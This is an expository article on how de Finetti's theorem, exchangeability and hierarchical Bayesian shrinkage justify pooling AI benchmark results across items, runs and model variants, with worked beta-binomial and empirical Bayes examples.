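# De Finetti's theorem and ergodic decomposition as grounds for pooling AI evaluation results

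## What does it mean to pool AI evaluation results?

An AI evaluation gives a system a set of questions or tasks and scores the answers. Pooling the results means using some of them to help estimate something else. For example, an evaluator might use a model's algebra results to help judge its geometry, or the results from last month's release to help judge this month's. Statisticians have long pooled results from schools and clinical trials in this way. Pooling is useful in AI partly because evaluations can be expensive. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) noted that a single task in some benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) could cost hundreds of dollars to run. They designed *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

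Pooling evaluation results is useful only to the extent that the results resemble one another. Two theorems of probability make that resemblance precise: de Finetti's theorem, which Bruno de Finetti published in 1930, and its generalisation, the ergodic decomposition. Each starts from a judgement of symmetry, that rearranging the data in certain ways would make no difference. Most pooling methods assume that unknown qualities, such as the true success rates of several models, are independent draws from a common distribution. The theorems show when a judgement of symmetry justifies this assumption.

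### The response table

The results of an AI evaluation form a table with systems as rows, test questions as columns and scores in the cells. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, calls this table the response matrix and lists dozens of real ones. The matrix for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. The one for SWE-bench Verified, where systems fix bugs in real software projects, has 134 rows and 500 columns.

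Here is a much smaller, invented one. Each cell gives the number of successes in five attempts.

| Model variant | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base release | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 | 0/5 | 12/20 |
| Fine-tune | 5/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 13/20 |
| Quantised copy | 5/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 0/5 | 9/20 |

An *item* is one question or task, scored for each model that attempts it. A *model variant* is one of a set of related AI systems, here a base release, a fine-tune (the same model after further training) and a quantised copy (the same model stored at lower numerical precision). A *run* is one attempt by one variant at one item. Runs of the same variant on the same item can differ because language models generate text partly at random.

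*Latent quality* is the unobserved long-run success rate or ability that an evaluator uses a score to estimate. The 2/5 in the base release's row estimates how often that model would solve item 3 over endless runs. The 12/20 estimates the model's broader success rate on items like these. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook *AI Measurement Science* rests on the premise that evaluation is inference about such hidden properties from observed responses.

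Real tables are messier in ways that matter for pooling. When a model works as an agent, its row stands for the model plus its scaffold, the surrounding software that lets it search, use tools and recover from errors, so the row's score partly measures the scaffold. Cells can also be empty for systematic reasons. In the table for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that keeps adding problems, Stanford AIMS Lab found only 88.8% of the cells filled, because older models had attempted only the earlier problems. Newer models tend to be stronger, so the cells are not missing at random.

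Many published tables report a single run per cell, so readers can't tell how much the scores would change on a second run. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of repeated runs on reasoning tasks, found that the top model beat its nearest competitor in 88% of head-to-head runs. A single head-to-head run would therefore have had about a one in eight chance of not showing the better model ahead.

### The probability terms

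A *random variable* is a quantity whose value is uncertain and whose possible values have probabilities. The score of a run is a random variable that equals 1 for success and 0 for failure. Two random variables are *independent* if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities for the other. They are *identically distributed* if they take the same values with the same probabilities. Variables that are both independent and identically distributed are called *iid*, and the standard example is repeated tosses of a coin whose bias is known. *Correlation* measures how closely two variables move together, from −1 (perfectly opposed) to 1 (perfectly in step). Independent variables have correlation 0.

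Whether repeated runs are independent can depend on what the evaluator knows. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each, for a total of 15,840 runs. For the median model, two runs on the same problem had a correlation of about 0.74. Most problems were either within a model's reach or beyond it, and on average four in five produced five passes or five failures. Yet Zhou and colleagues treat the runs as independent *given* the model's probability of solving that problem. An evaluator who already knew that a model solves a certain problem 40% of the time would learn nothing about the second run from a failure on the first.

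This is *conditional independence*. According to a National Academies Press volume, it means that any systematic relationship among the observations is due entirely to the unobserved quantity behind them. Zhou and colleagues point out that this assumption would fail if a provider cached answers or changed its service between runs.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests for tool-using agents, may contain an example. Across 23 full runs of one 95-task configuration, scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. If the tasks within a run had succeeded or failed independently, each with a fixed success rate, the standard deviation should have been at most about 4.7 points, and well below that if some tasks were reliably easy and others reliably hard. With only 23 runs, the excess could be due to chance, or it could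 come from some condition shared by all tasks in a run.

The last two terms, *prior* and *posterior*, describe learning. A prior is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity before the data come in, and a posterior is the distribution after Bayes' theorem has taken the data into account. Suppose an evaluator thinks a new variant is equally likely to be weak, solving any given item with probability 0.2, or strong, solving it with probability 0.8. In either case, results on different items are independent given the variant's strength. Before any testing, the chance of success on each item is 0.5. If the variant solves item 1, the posterior probability that it is strong rises to 0.8, and the chance that it will solve item 2 rises to 0.68. If it solves item 2 as well, the chance for item 3 becomes 0.76. In this small example of pooling, the results on items 1 and 2 change the estimate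 for item 3 before anyone runs it.

### Exchangeability

Random variables are *exchangeable* if their joint distribution, meaning the probabilities of every combination of results, does not change when someone permutes the labels. For three items the condition is

$$p(x_1, x_2, x_3) = p(x_{\pi(1)}, x_{\pi(2)}, x_{\pi(3)})$$

for every reordering π of the numbers 1, 2 and 3.

*Bayesian Theory* (Bernardo and Smith, 2000) gives an example that carries over easily to AI evaluation. Suppose the evaluator has heard that a model solved exactly two of three items, but not which two. If 1 marks a solved item and 0 an unsolved one, the possible patterns are 011, 101 and 110, each with probability 1/3. Swapping any two item numbers leaves the same three equally likely patterns, so the results are exchangeable. They are also identically distributed, since each item has a 2/3 chance of having been solved.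 But they are not independent, because a failure on item 1 would make success on the other two certain.

The weak-or-strong variant also gives exchangeable results. The patterns 111 and 000 have probability 0.26 each and the other six have 0.08 each, so the order of successes and failures doesn't affect a pattern's probability. One success makes the next more likely in this variant but less likely in the example with exactly two solved items, so exchangeability allows dependence in either direction. Exchangeability is weaker than being iid, because every iid collection is exchangeable but neither of these examples is iid.

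Exchangeability is usefully weaker than independence. Bernardo and Smith observe that if the results were fully independent, past data would carry no information about future observations. *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) likewise explains that researchers can learn because exchangeable quantities may be dependent. Exchangeability is still a strong simplification. Twenty pass-or-fail items have over a million possible patterns, and a general joint distribution needs a probability for nearly every one. Poirier shows that under exchangeability, 20 numbers determine all of these probabilities.

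Exchangeability describes the evaluator's knowledge as much as the items. For Bernardo and Smith, it is the judgement that the labels are "uninformative". If a drawing pin is tossed repeatedly, they suggest, most people would see no reason to care about the order of the tosses. If the odd tosses used a metal pin and the even tosses a plastic-coated one, many would still judge the tosses exchangeable within each set, but not across both sets. An evaluator who knows only the item numbers in the table above may well judge the four items exchangeable, but one who has read them and seen that items 1 and 2 are arithmetic while item 4 is tax law probably will not.

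Ignoring the order of results can discard useful information. In the comments on statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a reader named Christian compared two sequences of 24 results, each with twelve successes. The successes are scattered in one sequence and consecutive in the other. Anyone who commits to exchangeability in advance must make the same prediction after either sequence. But to an evaluator testing a model over several weeks, the second sequence would look a lot like a change in the model.

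### Alone, merged or partially pooled

An evaluator could estimate each of the three variants in the invented table from its own runs, which gives 0.60, 0.65 and 0.45. Merging all the runs gives 34 successes in 60, or 0.57 for every variant. *Partial pooling* estimates each variant from both its own data and the distribution learned across all of them. In a simple model, this puts each estimate somewhere between the variant's own score and the common average.

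A case study from Stan, a Bayesian statistics software project, explains what each choice assumes. Merging assumes that every unit has the same chance of success, so the population has no variance. Separate estimates treat the units as unrelated, which is equivalent to assuming a population with infinite variance. Partial pooling assumes that the units differ but belong to one population, whose variance it estimates from the data.

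The case study uses the first 45 times at bat of 18 baseball players in 1970. The three best starters hit at rates of 0.40, 0.38 and 0.36, then at 0.35, 0.30 and 0.28 over the rest of the season. The three worst started at 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16, then hit at 0.28, 0.32 and 0.20. The separate estimates exaggerated the differences between players, but those differences were partly real, and the merged estimate of 0.27 would have ignored them.

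Merging repeated runs also misstates uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues calculated the interval that results when an evaluator combines a model's 495 runs (99 problems, five runs each) into one proportion, as if each run were on a separate problem. For predicting performance on new problems, the interval was about half as wide as it should have been, because five runs on one problem carry much less information than one run on each of five problems. For the model's score on those 99 problems alone, it was about twice as wide as it should have been, because the calculation counts stable differences in difficulty as noise.

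Gelman argues that units can be exchangeable without being identical. He is answering a common objection to partial pooling, which is that the units plainly differ. The statistician Oscar Kempthorne raised it in 1972 about schools, asking how anyone could call them exchangeable when records show that they differ widely. Gelman replies that if the units are very different, the estimated variation between them will be large and the method will pool little. If the evaluator knows what makes them different, the evaluator can add it to the model as a predictor. This reply seems right, but the evaluator still has to notice which differences to include.

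### Pooling across items and pooling across models

An evaluator can pool along a row of the table or down a column. Pooling along the base release's row means using its results on items 1, 2 and 4 to infer its result on item 3, or on a fifth item not yet written. Pooling down the column for item 3 means using the results of the fine-tune and the quantised copy to infer the result of the base release, or of a fourth variant. The two uses need separate assumptions, and Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, separates the corresponding judgements in a medical example. Patients' responses to a drug may be exchangeable within each group of patients, but whether the groups' average responses are exchangeable with one another is a further judgement.

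Pooling across items for one model requires symmetry among the items. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) assumes this symmetry in layers for MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering many academic subjects. It treats subjects as exchangeable within a broad domain, and questions as conditionally independent given the model's accuracy in their subject. Luettgau and colleagues pool one level up, across whole domains. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, and estimated success rates of 0.47 and 0.84. A plain average over all the items would be about 0.78, which is close to the reasoning rate mostly because there were more reasoning items. Their partially pooled overall estimate lies halfway between the two domain rates. But two domains provide very little information about how much domains vary, so the estimate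 of that variation must depend a good deal on the prior.

Pooling across model variants requires symmetry among the models. When Luettgau and colleagues compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, they also assume that each model's overall ability is drawn from a common distribution. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, need a similar symmetry for a different purpose. They use earlier tasks with real data to learn how misleading synthetic data tend to be, then correct the results for a new task that has only synthetic data. The correction is valid if the new task is exchangeable with the earlier ones. If each task is the evaluation of one model, the newest model must not stand out from its predecessors in any relevant way.

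Either symmetry can hold without the other. An evaluator who draws items at random from a large question bank has good grounds for treating the items as exchangeable, but this sampling is no reason to treat three variants as exchangeable when two of them descend from the first. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) treats the step from observed items to further items as a separate empirical inference. It also warns that shared training or distillation (training one model on another's outputs) may make systems dependent without making them behave alike.

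An analysis can also assume only one of the two. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats questions as random effects, drawn from a wider population, and models as fixed effects, each with its own parameter and no assumed population. Applied to six models on MMLU-Pro, the method can support a claim about how those six would compare on new questions, but not about how a seventh model would perform.

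## What does de Finetti's theorem prove?

De Finetti's 1930 note on the theorem contained almost no philosophy. In his 1937 paper *La prévision*, he first connected the mathematics to his view that every probability is somebody's degree of belief.

The weak-or-strong variant in the previous section illustrates the easy half of the theorem. The evaluator assumed a hidden strength and results that were independent given that strength, which made the results exchangeable. De Finetti proved the converse, that anyone who judges an infinite sequence of passes and failures exchangeable must assign the same probabilities as someone who believes in a hidden success rate and is unsure of its value.

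### The theorem for passes and failures

Let $X_1, X_2, \dots$ be an infinite exchangeable sequence of results, each 1 or 0, where a permutation may move any finite number of positions. Then there is exactly one probability distribution $\mu$ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every length $n$ and every pattern $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$P(X_1=x_1,\dots,X_n=x_n)=\int_0^1 \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,\mu(d\theta), \qquad s=x_1+\dots+x_n.$$

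The left side is the probability of one particular pattern with $s$ successes. On the right, $\theta$ is a possible value of the long-run success rate. If the results were independent with success probability $\theta$, the pattern would have probability $\theta^s(1-\theta)^{n-s}$. The integral averages this probability over all values of $\theta$, weighted by $\mu$. Statisticians call $\mu$ the *mixing distribution*, and a Bayesian reads it as a prior over the latent quality $\theta$.

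For the weak-or-strong variant, $\mu$ puts half its weight on 0.2 and half on 0.8, so the integral is a sum of two terms. Three successes in a row have probability 0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.26, as before.

A second part of the theorem ties $\theta$ to something observable. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) presents a version in which the observed distribution of results converges as the sequence grows. For passes and failures, this means that, with probability 1, the share of successes tends to a limit $\Theta$, and $\mu$ is the distribution of $\Theta$. Unlike the long-run average for a coin of known bias, $\Theta$ is random. Fortini and Petrone explain that this is because someone who has seen only finitely many results does not yet know which limit the sequence has. The share of successes for the weak-or-strong variant,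 for example, will tend to either 0.2 or 0.8.

### Why it holds

The proof needs little more than counting. Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti’s Gambit*, sketches a version that follows the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman. To find the probability of a pattern in the first $n$ results, imagine continuing to a much larger number $N$, and let $K$ be the number of successes among all $N$. If the evaluator learned that $K=k$, exchangeability would make every arrangement of those $k$ successes equally likely. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ arrangements, and $\binom{N-n}{k-s}$ of them begin with the pattern, so

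$$P(\text{pattern}\mid K=k)=\binom{N-n}{k-s}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

This is also the probability of drawing the pattern, without replacement, from an urn of $N$ balls of which $k$ are marked.

Drawing a few balls from a large urn without replacement gives nearly the same probabilities as drawing with replacement. For example, if 40% of the balls are marked and drawing a marked ball counts as a success, the sequence success, success, failure has probability 0.1 without replacement from an urn of 10 balls and 0.09605 from an urn of 1,000. With replacement, the probability is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096.

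The evaluator does not know $K$, so the overall probability of the pattern is an average of these urn probabilities, weighted by how likely each value of $K$ is. All that remains is to let $N$ grow. Write $S_M$ for the number of successes in the first $M$ results. A short calculation from exchangeability gives, for $M<N$,

$$E\left[\left(\frac{S_M}{M}-\frac{S_N}{N}\right)^2\right]=P(X_1=1,X_2=0)\left(\frac1M-\frac1N\right).$$

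The right side shrinks to zero as $M$ and $N$ grow, so the share of successes tends to a limit. The urn probabilities tend to $\theta^s(1-\theta)^{n-s}$, the weights tend to $\mu$, and the average becomes the integral in the theorem.

The sequence must be infinite so that $N$ can grow without changing the probabilities for the first $n$ results. A benchmark with a fixed number of items does not automatically meet this condition.

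### Pólya's urn

Pólya's urn is an example in which the fixed success rate is not obvious. The urn starts with $a$ white balls and $b$ black ones. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever, so each white draw makes white more likely on the next.

The draws are exchangeable all the same. Starting from one ball of each colour, the pattern white, white, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Black, white, white has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The denominators grow by one at each draw whatever the colour, and the numerators are the same numbers in a different order. In general, a pattern with $s$ white balls in $n$ draws has probability

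$$\frac{a(a+1)\cdots(a+s-1)\;\,b(b+1)\cdots(b+n-s-1)}{(a+b)(a+b+1)\cdots(a+b+n-1)}.$$

To find the mixing distribution, rewrite this with the Beta function, $B(a,b)=\int_0^1\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}d\theta$, which for whole numbers equals $(a-1)!\,(b-1)!/(a+b-1)!$. The fraction becomes

$$\frac{B(a+s,\,b+n-s)}{B(a,b)}=\int_0^1\theta^s(1-\theta)^{n-s}\;\frac{\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}\,d\theta.$$

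This has the form of de Finetti's formula. Only one mixing distribution can fit, so it must be the *Beta distribution* with parameters $a$ and $b$, which has density $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}/B(a,b)$. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the density is flat, so the share of white draws is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

After $s$ white balls in $n$ draws, the probability of white on the next draw is $(a+s)/(a+b+n)$. An evaluator with a Beta prior uses the same rule to predict the next result. The base release in the invented table solved item 3 in two of five runs, so a flat prior gives a probability of 3/7, or 0.43, that it solves the item on a sixth run. The rule also takes little computation. Schwarz notes that a full list of probabilities for 50 coin tosses would have over a quadrillion entries. A Beta distribution needs two numbers, and each new result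 adds 1 to one of them.

### Why the correlation is never negative

The theorem limits how exchangeable results can depend on one another. The *covariance* of two results is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it has the same sign as their correlation. Given $\Theta$, two different results $X_i$ and $X_j$ are independent and each has mean $\Theta$. So $E[X_iX_j]=E[\Theta^2]$, while $E[X_i]\,E[X_j]=(E[\Theta])^2$, and therefore

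$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j)=E[\Theta^2]-(E[\Theta])^2=\mathrm{Var}(\Theta)\ge 0.$$

All of the correlation between results comes from uncertainty about the latent quality. In the weak-or-strong variant, $\Theta$ has variance 0.09 and a single result has variance 0.25, so the correlation is $0.09/0.25 = 0.36$. For Pólya's urn the correlation is $1/(a+b+1)$, so an urn that starts with many balls behaves almost like a coin of known bias.

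Zhou and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.74 between two runs on the same programming problem. If a model succeeds in half of its runs, the identity implies that its solve rates have a standard deviation of about 0.43 across problems. The largest possible value is 0.5, which would require the model to always solve half of the problems and never solve the rest.

The theorem does not apply to results that are negatively correlated. In the example where a model has solved exactly two of three items, any two results have a correlation of −0.5, so the three results cannot be the start of an infinite exchangeable sequence. An agent that works through a list of tasks on one shared compute budget could also produce negatively correlated results, because effort spent on one task leaves less for the others.

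### Scores other than pass and fail

Many evaluations record a grade from 1 to 5, a completion time or a written answer. In 1955 Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended the theorem to general outcomes. In their version, a whole distribution $F$ over the possible outcomes takes the place of the single number $\theta$:

$$P(X_1\in A_1,\dots,X_n\in A_n)=\int F(A_1)\cdots F(A_n)\,\mu(dF).$$

Each $A_i$ is a set of outcomes, such as "a grade of 4 or 5", and $F(A_i)$ is its probability under $F$. *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures* (Orbanz and Roy, 2013) describes the formula as first drawing a distribution $F$ from $\mu$, then drawing every result independently from $F$. For grades, $F$ is five probabilities that sum to 1, while for completion times it is a curve, so the prior $\mu$ is a distribution over curves.

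Exchangeability gives no reason to expect that curve to be a bell curve or to belong to any other standard family. An analyst who models the logarithm of completion time as normal is making an additional assumption. The covariance identity still holds for any numerical score with finite variance, with the mean of $F$ in place of $\Theta$.

Fortini and Petrone state the theorem for outcomes that take values in a complete separable metric space. This technical condition allows outcomes to be numbers, lists of numbers or infinite sequences.

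### Applying the theorem twice

An outcome may itself be an infinite sequence, so an analyst can obtain a common prior by applying the theorem to whole rows of results.

Donald and Swanson (2025) introduce it in *An Aldous-Hoover type representation for row exchangeable arrays* with a souvenir machine that presses pennies. The machine is broken and mangles each penny differently, so every penny has its own probability of landing heads. The machine may also have tendencies, for example to produce pennies that favour heads. Someone who tosses many pennies from it learns about both the individual pennies and the machine.

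In an evaluation, the pennies could be model variants and the tosses could be repeated runs on one item. Let $X_{ij}$ be the result of run $j$ on variant $i$. Within each row, de Finetti's theorem gives a latent quality $\theta_i$, the limiting share of successes. The same calculation turns row 1 into $\theta_1$ and row 2 into $\theta_2$, so if the rows are exchangeable as whole sequences, the latent qualities are exchangeable as well. Applying Hewitt and Savage's version to $\theta_1,\theta_2,\dots$ then gives a random distribution $G$, such that

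$$\theta_1,\theta_2,\dots\mid G\;\overset{\text{iid}}{\sim}\;G,\qquad X_{i1},X_{i2},\dots\mid\theta_i\;\overset{\text{iid}}{\sim}\;\text{Bernoulli}(\theta_i).$$

A Bernoulli($\theta$) result is a pass with probability $\theta$ and a failure otherwise. The distribution $G$ is the unknown common prior that partial pooling assumes. Donald and Swanson call it the row distribution generator. They also prove that, given the latent qualities, all results in all rows are independent and $G$ provides no further information about the results.

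Donald and Swanson assume an array with infinitely many rows and columns, whose entries lie in a complete separable metric space. They call it row exchangeable if each row is an exchangeable sequence and the sequence of whole rows is exchangeable. They treat this as equivalent to a stronger condition, that the joint distribution stays the same when the rows are reordered and the entries within each row are shuffled, with a *different* shuffle for each row.

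These conditions are not quite equivalent. Suppose every row is a copy of one sequence of fair coin tosses. Each row is exchangeable, and swapping identical rows changes nothing, but shuffling row 1 alone breaks its match with row 2. The latent qualities all equal 1/2, so they are still iid given a common prior, but the results in different rows are not independent given those qualities. An analyst who counted 100 rows of 10 tosses as 1,000 tosses would be counting the same 10 tosses 100 times. Donald and Swanson's proof that all the results are independent given the latent qualities uses the separate shuffles, so an evaluator should check that condition.

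Repeated runs usually meet this condition, because run 3 of the base release has no special connection to run 3 of the fine-tune. An exception would be if the evaluator carried out all the third runs in the same hour with the same faulty tool. Shuffling each variant's results separately makes much less sense when the columns are items. Item 4 is the same tax question for every variant, and a hard question tends to be hard for all of them, so such tables need a different symmetry.

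### What the theorem leaves open

In partial pooling, latent qualities are independent draws from a common prior only for someone who knows that prior, a condition that summaries often omit. Results on one variant carry information about another only because the prior is uncertain. Suppose an evaluator thinks the variants are equally likely to come from a family in which 90% are strong or from one in which 10% are. Before testing, the second variant has a 50% chance of being strong. If the first variant turns out to be strong, the 90% family becomes nine times as likely as the other, and the second variant's chance rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the evaluator had known from the start that the variants came from the 90% family, the second variant's chance would have been 0.9 regardless of the first result.

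The theorem also doesn't help in choosing a prior. Orbanz and Roy point out that *every* distribution over $F$ is the prior for some exchangeable sequence, so exchangeability rules out none of them. They also warn that the posterior is sure to settle on the right answer only if the assumed prior generated the data. Suppose an evaluator assumes that a variant's success rate is either 0.2 or 0.8, when it is actually 0.6. After 60 successes in 100 runs, the odds in favour of 0.8 would be more than a trillion to one. A prior that spreads some weight over the whole interval avoids this particular failure.

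With two levels, analysts must also choose a prior for $G$. This prior is a distribution over distributions or, for general outcomes, as Donald and Swanson note, a distribution over distributions over distributions. Data can constrain $G$ only as fast as new units arrive. Endless runs on three variants would reveal their three latent qualities exactly, but three draws are very little evidence about the shape of $G$. Analysts often assume that $G$ belongs to a simple family, such as the Beta distributions, and put a prior on its two parameters. The theorem permits that choice but does not support it over any other.

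### Is the latent quality real?

De Finetti held that every probability is a degree of belief, measurable by the odds at which a person would bet, so he did not regard $\theta$ as a property of coins or of anything else. *The subjective theory* (Gillies, 2000) describes the problem he faced. On his view, a coin has no "unknown probability" of landing heads, yet statisticians routinely estimate unknown probabilities, and physicists publish the half-lives of isotopes. Frank Ramsey, who developed the subjective theory independently in Cambridge, accepted that there was also a second kind of probability. De Finetti rejected it and used exchangeability to explain why people reason as if it existed.

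On his reading, $\theta$ is a device for prediction. Fortini and Petrone call parameters "just a tool in the learning process" that leads from past observations to future ones. In their example, an urn has a fixed but unknown composition. The formula describes an experiment in which someone picks the composition at random and then draws from the urn, though nobody picked it that way. These two stages describe how the observer uses information, and the physical process may be quite different. Pólya's urn is a stronger example, because it has no fixed success rate at the start for $\theta$ to describe.

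The rival reading treats $\theta$ as a *propensity*, a real tendency of a system to succeed under given conditions. This reading is attractive for repeated runs of one model on one item. With fixed weights, a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and these probabilities determine how often it would solve the item. The case for this reading is weaker for a success rate across items, because that rate depends on which other items an evaluator would count as similar.

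Realists about chance also face a puzzle, because any sequence of results is compatible with any chance strictly between 0 and 1. A coin with a 90% chance of heads can still land tails every time. Schwarz asks why results should be a guide to chances if the two are separate basic facts. To connect them, Bayesian realists usually assume that results are independent given the chance, and that one's confidence in a success should equal its chance when that chance is known. De Finetti derives both assumptions from a single symmetry of belief.

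Critics of this "exchangeability reduction", as Gillies calls it, ask where the symmetry comes from. Few people have opinions about the probability of each of a million patterns. The critics argue that people judge the order irrelevant because they picture the same coin being tossed in the same way, with earlier tosses having no effect on later ones. But that is a picture of an iid process with an unknown chance, which is the idea de Finetti wanted to do without.

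An argument from Schwarz supports the objection. Under exchangeability, sixteen tosses that strictly alternate between heads and tails are as probable as an irregular sequence with eight of each. If heads is the better bet after the alternating sequence but not after the irregular one, then adding a head to each gives two longer sequences with the same counts but different probabilities, so exchangeability fails. Schwarz concludes that rational priors are not exchangeable. He suggests that people reason as if they were because the brain has limited memory and stores its expectations as a distribution over chances. If that is right, belief in chances comes first and produces the symmetry, the reverse of de Finetti's order. This explanation is a conjecture about psychology, and Schwarz offers no experimental evidence for it.

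Subjectivists can reply that the definition of exchangeability mentions only observable results and somebody's probabilities for them, and that the alternative is the obscure idea. In a 1974 preface quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, de Finetti argued that frequentists need individual trials to be equally probable and independent, but can hardly define either notion for a single trial within their theory. Pólya's urn also helps the subjectivists, because someone who understands how it works will judge its draws exchangeable without believing that they are independent trials with a fixed chance.

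De Finetti called talk of independent events with a fixed but unknown probability "nebulous". Hintikka (1970), in *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, doubts that this older idea is so obscure. De Finetti himself explained elsewhere that to a subjectivist "independent" means having no influence on one's opinion, which Hintikka finds clear enough. Hintikka also examines de Finetti's contrast between a biased coin and an urn of unknown composition. The difference seems to be that anyone can open the urn and count the balls. By that standard, a model's average over the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified is like the urn, while its average over all the software bugs it might ever be given is like the coin.

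The subjectivist reply is logically sound, but the objection still matters in practice. Except in special cases like Pólya's urn, an evaluator's best reasons for judging runs exchangeable are facts about how the runs were produced, such as that each used the same weights, the same settings and a fresh context. A subjectivist can accept those facts as reasons without treating $\theta$ as a further fact. If a subjectivist and a realist learned that the provider had replaced the model after the seventh run, both would have the same reason to stop treating the runs as exchangeable.

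## How does a shared prior change an estimate?

If the units' latent qualities come from a common prior, Bayes' theorem determines how far each unit's estimate should move from its own score towards the group average. A Beta prior makes this easy to calculate for passes and failures.

### The beta-binomial update

Suppose a variant's success rate $\theta$ has a Beta prior with parameters $a$ and $b$, and the variant solves $s$ of $n$ items, with results that are independent given $\theta$. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior density by the probability of the data. Leaving out constants, the product is

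$$\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}\times\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}=\theta^{a+s-1}(1-\theta)^{b+n-s-1}.$$

This is the shape of another Beta density, so the posterior is Beta$(a+s,\;b+n-s)$. Its mean, which serves as the estimate, is the same fraction as in the prediction rule for Pólya's urn:

$$\frac{a+s}{a+b+n}=w\,\frac{s}{n}+(1-w)\,\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+a+b}.$$

The estimate is a weighted average of the variant's own score, $s/n$, and the common mean, $a/(a+b)$. The common mean has the same weight as $a+b$ extra results, where $a+b$ is the prior's *concentration*.

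With a Beta(16, 4) prior, the common mean is 0.8 and the concentration is 20. A variant that answers 6 of 10 items correctly scores 0.60, but its estimate is 22/30, or 0.733. A variant that answers 60 of 100 correctly has the same score, but its estimate is 76/120, or 0.633. Statisticians call this movement from the score towards the common mean *shrinkage*. It is smaller for the second variant because that variant's own score has five sixths of the weight in its estimate, compared with one third for the first.

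A high concentration means the units are very similar. Under Beta(16, 4), latent qualities have a standard deviation of 0.09. Beta(1.6, 0.4) has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.23, and with that prior the estimate for the variant with 6 correct out of 10 is 0.633.

### Estimating the prior

Evaluators rarely know $a$ and $b$ in advance, so they estimate them from the units' scores. Those scores vary partly because the units differ and partly by chance. Evaluators can calculate how much variance chance alone would produce and subtract it from the observed variance to estimate how much the units really differ.

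The book chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* derives the estimate for $N$ units whose scores $z_i$ have normal errors with variance 1. If the latent qualities are normal with mean 0 and variance $A$, the best estimate multiplies each score by $1-1/(A+1)$. The scores have variance $A+1$, so an evaluator who doesn't know $A$ can use their sum of squares, $S$, to estimate $1/(A+1)$ as $(N-2)/S$, which is correct on average.

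This is *empirical Bayes*, which estimates the prior from the data and then treats it as known. The expected total squared error is $1+2/(NA)$ times what it would be if the evaluator knew $A$. With $A=1$, the error is 20% larger for 10 units and 2% larger for 100.

A full *hierarchical model* puts a further prior on $a$ and $b$, or on $A$, and averages over the values that fit the data. This usually gives wider intervals, because it includes the uncertainty about the prior. The chapter also gives a correction that widens the empirical Bayes interval in a similar way. With 17 other units and estimates that keep 21% of each unit's deviation from the centre, the corrected interval for a unit two standard errors from the centre is 1.6 times as long as the uncorrected one.

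The number of units limits how well either method can learn the spread. If latent qualities have variance $A$ and luck adds $v/n$ to the variance of a score on $n$ items, the estimate of $A$ has a standard error of roughly

$$\left(A+\frac{v}{n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{2}{N-1}}.$$

More items per unit reduce $v/n$, but only more units reduce the square root. The table gives this error as a percentage of $A$, for latent qualities that are roughly normal with the same spread as Beta(16, 4).

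| Units | 10 items each | 100 items each | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300% | 120% | 100% |
| 9 | 150% | 60% | 50% |
| 51 | 60% | 24% | 20% |

Testing nine variants on 100 items each gives 900 results, but these are no more informative about the spread among variants than the 510 results from testing 51 variants on 10 items each. With three variants, the error in the estimated variance is as large as the variance itself, even with unlimited items per variant.

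The choice of method can also change an estimate a great deal. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated the share of variation due to differences between agents on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The estimate was 4% with a linear mixed model and 47% with a Bayesian version of that model.

### Eighteen baseball players

The baseball data described earlier come from *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975). Efron and Morris tested whether shrinkage would predict players' later results better than the players' own early averages. They included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because they expected an extreme case to be hard for the method. The other 17 were all the players the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats in either of two weekly lists.

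The early averages had a standard deviation of 0.070, and luck alone would have produced about 0.066. The method therefore treated most of the differences as luck and moved every player about 80% of the way to the common average of 0.265. Albert (2024) reports in *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium* that the total squared error fell from 0.077 to 0.022. Efron and Morris found that it fell from 17.56 to 5.01 on a transformed scale that makes the effect of luck equally large for every player.

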